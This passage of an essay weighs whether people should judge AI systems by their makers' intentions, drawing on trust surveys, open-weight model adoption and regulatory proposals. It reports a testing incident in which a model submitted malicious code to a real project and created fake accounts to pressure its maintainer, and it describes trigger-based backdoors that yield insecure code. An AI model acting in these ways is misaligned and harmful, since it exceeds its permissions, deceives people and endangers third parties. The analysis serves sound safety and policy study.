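People who distrusted the government trusted the two systems about equally. People who trusted the government trusted DeepSeek more than the other system, especially in the emotional sense. Everyone judged the same two products, so a difference in quality cannot easily explain why the gap depended on trust in the government.

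However, Huang and colleagues asked about the government, not about the companies' motives. Their result fits confidence better than trust in makers, because people who believe that their government enforces rules for AI have a reason to expect a domestic product to be safe. National pride, which the survey did not measure, could also explain the result. People who trusted the government also gave ChatGPT higher scores, so some of them may have been more trusting in general. The sample was mostly students and is not representative of China.

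None of these studies can show that people are right to judge a system by its makers, because that depends on how well the makers' intentions predict what the system does.

### When good intentions do not reach the system

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well several AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off, so that the testers could see everything the models were able to do. In 10 of 122 runs, the model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software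 project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and there is no reason to think the company wanted it. So even a user who knew Anthropic's intentions perfectly would have had no warning of what the model would do.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model back into simulated versions of the situation. It often continued the attack even in circumstances where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. One possible explanation is that the training meant to make the model behave well carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the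 researchers could not test this without detailed information about the training. They found similar problems, usually less severe, in models from more than one company, which suggests that developers across the industry have trouble turning good intentions into good behaviour.

The testers had deliberately removed safeguards that Anthropic's generally available models have, so the nine runs out of 43 are not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. The people who designed the test presumably meant well too, but they gave the agents live internet access, which is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A maker's honesty matters a great deal after something has gone wrong, even if it could not have prevented it, and good intentions probably helped here. AISI disclosed the incident within about a week, it and Anthropic published separate analyses, and they arranged for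 METR, an independent evaluator, to review the records.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth learning more about a maker's intentions. Suppose that a user is 95% sure that a company means well, that a well-meaning company has an 80% chance of building a system that serves its users, and that any other company has a 30% chance. The chance that the system will serve her is

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 77.5%

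If she became certain that the company meant well, the chance would rise only to 80%. If instead better methods gave well-meaning companies a 90% chance of success, it would rise to 87%. But if she had started only 50% sure that the company meant well, the chance would have been 55%, and becoming certain would have raised it by 25 points. Evidence about a company's intentions is therefore most useful when they are in doubt, which is also when the company's own assurances are least convincing.

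### How much users can learn about a maker's intentions

The argument for judging AI systems by their makers is that the systems cannot show their motives, but companies' motives are also hard to discern. A large developer has thousands of employees who want different things. Its leaders may leave, and investors may put pressure on those who stay. Its public statements do not help much, because nearly every AI company says it cares about safety, and a careless company can say so as easily as a careful one. Actions that a careless company would be reluctant to take, such as delaying a release, are better evidence.

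Manzini and colleagues give Volkswagen as one example of a company that betrayed its customers' trust. In 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software in millions of diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only while a test was running. Customers who had bought the cars because they believed Volkswagen cared about the environment had no way to check its managers' intentions. In this case it was easier to check the product, and doing so exposed those intentions. Independent researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found far more pollution than the laboratory tests had.

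A company that wants profit has a reason to make its AI assistant useful, because an assistant that gives useless answers will lose customers. The company's incentives diverge from users' interests where users cannot notice the difference. A traveller can tell whether her assistant booked a flight, but not whether a better one was available from an airline that had not paid for special treatment. Users can reasonably count on a profit-seeking company for the qualities they can observe, but should want outside evidence about the rest.

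An excellent record does not remove the need to consider a system's makers, because the record describes the system as it was. Many companies run their assistants on their own computers and can change them overnight. Manzini and colleagues point out that an update could let an assistant collect more data about its user or make payments on their behalf. Someone who has tested such an assistant thoroughly still depends on what its developer decides to do next. This is probably the best reason to accept the weak version of the argument, and it applies only while the maker controls the product.

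### Relying on makers one does not trust

Open-weight models let customers take over much of that control, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that use these Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

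According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, and it estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Both companies told the investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them.

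The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that the models were being adopted because they were cheap, customisable and close to the frontier in performance. They compared this to small American phone carriers continuing to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei because it was affordable and worked, even after Congress had warned against doing so in 2012.

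This is a counterexample to the strong version of the argument if the companies distrust the Chinese developers. But the distrust in these reports comes from the committees, and Airbnb may have no strong opinion about Alibaba's motives. Even so, Airbnb appears to depend on the model because it controls the model and can see how well it works, and neither reason requires it to believe that Alibaba wishes Airbnb well.

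A defender of the strong version could reply that Airbnb only *relies* on Qwen and does not trust it. But this would make the strong version true by definition, because any case in which people depend on a system without considering its makers' motives would count as reliance. The strong version would also no longer help a company decide whether to use the model.

The maker's intentions matter more for some contracts than for others. Alibaba's intentions matter little for the contract "summarise this phone call accurately" but a good deal for the contract "never sabotage our software". The committees acknowledge that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, and a company can measure for itself how often the model answers guests' questions correctly. But the committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that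 ordinary evaluations may not detect. For instance, a developer could train a model to write insecure code when a rare trigger appears, much like the poisoned image classifiers described earlier, and a customer who downloads the model would get this behaviour too.

It is also hard to say who made these systems. When a guest asks Airbnb's assistant for help, the answer depends on how Alibaba trained the model and how Airbnb customised it, and the guest may not know that Alibaba is involved. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities that developers extracted from American models, so some of the assistant's behaviour may come from an American laboratory that never agreed to take part.

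Manzini and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The developer of the underlying model cannot anticipate every way others will use it, and the company that builds a product on it may not have full access to the model. If something goes wrong, each can plausibly blame the other. According to the argument from makers' intentions, the guest should trust the makers, but their intentions may conflict. If three companies shape a product and each independently has a 90% chance of meaning well, the chance that all three do is about 73%. Someone who can test the finished product has less need to estimate these probabilities.

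### When makers ask for outside checks

Some makers say that the public should not have to depend on their good intentions. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested an outline for a US law on the most advanced AI systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators based inside AI companies, speed limits on using AI to build stronger AI, and control over the pace of AI development generally. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps and has begun working with embedded evaluators.

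Amodei accepts part of the argument from makers' intentions, since he thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also believes one company's good choices can spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he accepts that commercial competition can drive companies in the opposite direction, and that a company that leads by example speeds up the whole field by being ahead. These are good reasons to want binding rules, which would also apply to companies with worse intentions.

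Critics reply that the makers would benefit from such rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was responding to an essay from September, and his objection has less force against the November proposals, which rely on laws and government powers rather than self-policing. Even so, a company that helps to write the laws may still shape them in its favour. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the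 proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

People can judge the proposals without settling what Amodei's motives are, because a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons or a bad one out of sincere concern. His stake in the outcome is a reason to examine each rule closely and ask whom it would restrain. Compulsory audits would make it harder for a large, careless company to hide problems, but their fixed cost, which Anthropic could easily afford, might keep a small, careful competitor out of the market. A waiting period would delay whichever company was ahead, which counts against the charge of self-interest if that company is Anthropic. But Anthropic would keep its lead if its rivals had to wait just as long at the same stage.

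The value of the voluntary steps, however, does depend on the company's intentions. Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement if it becomes expensive, and outsiders who want to predict whether it will have to judge its leaders or the pressures on them. A law with penalties would make outsiders less dependent on such judgments, if someone outside the company enforced it.
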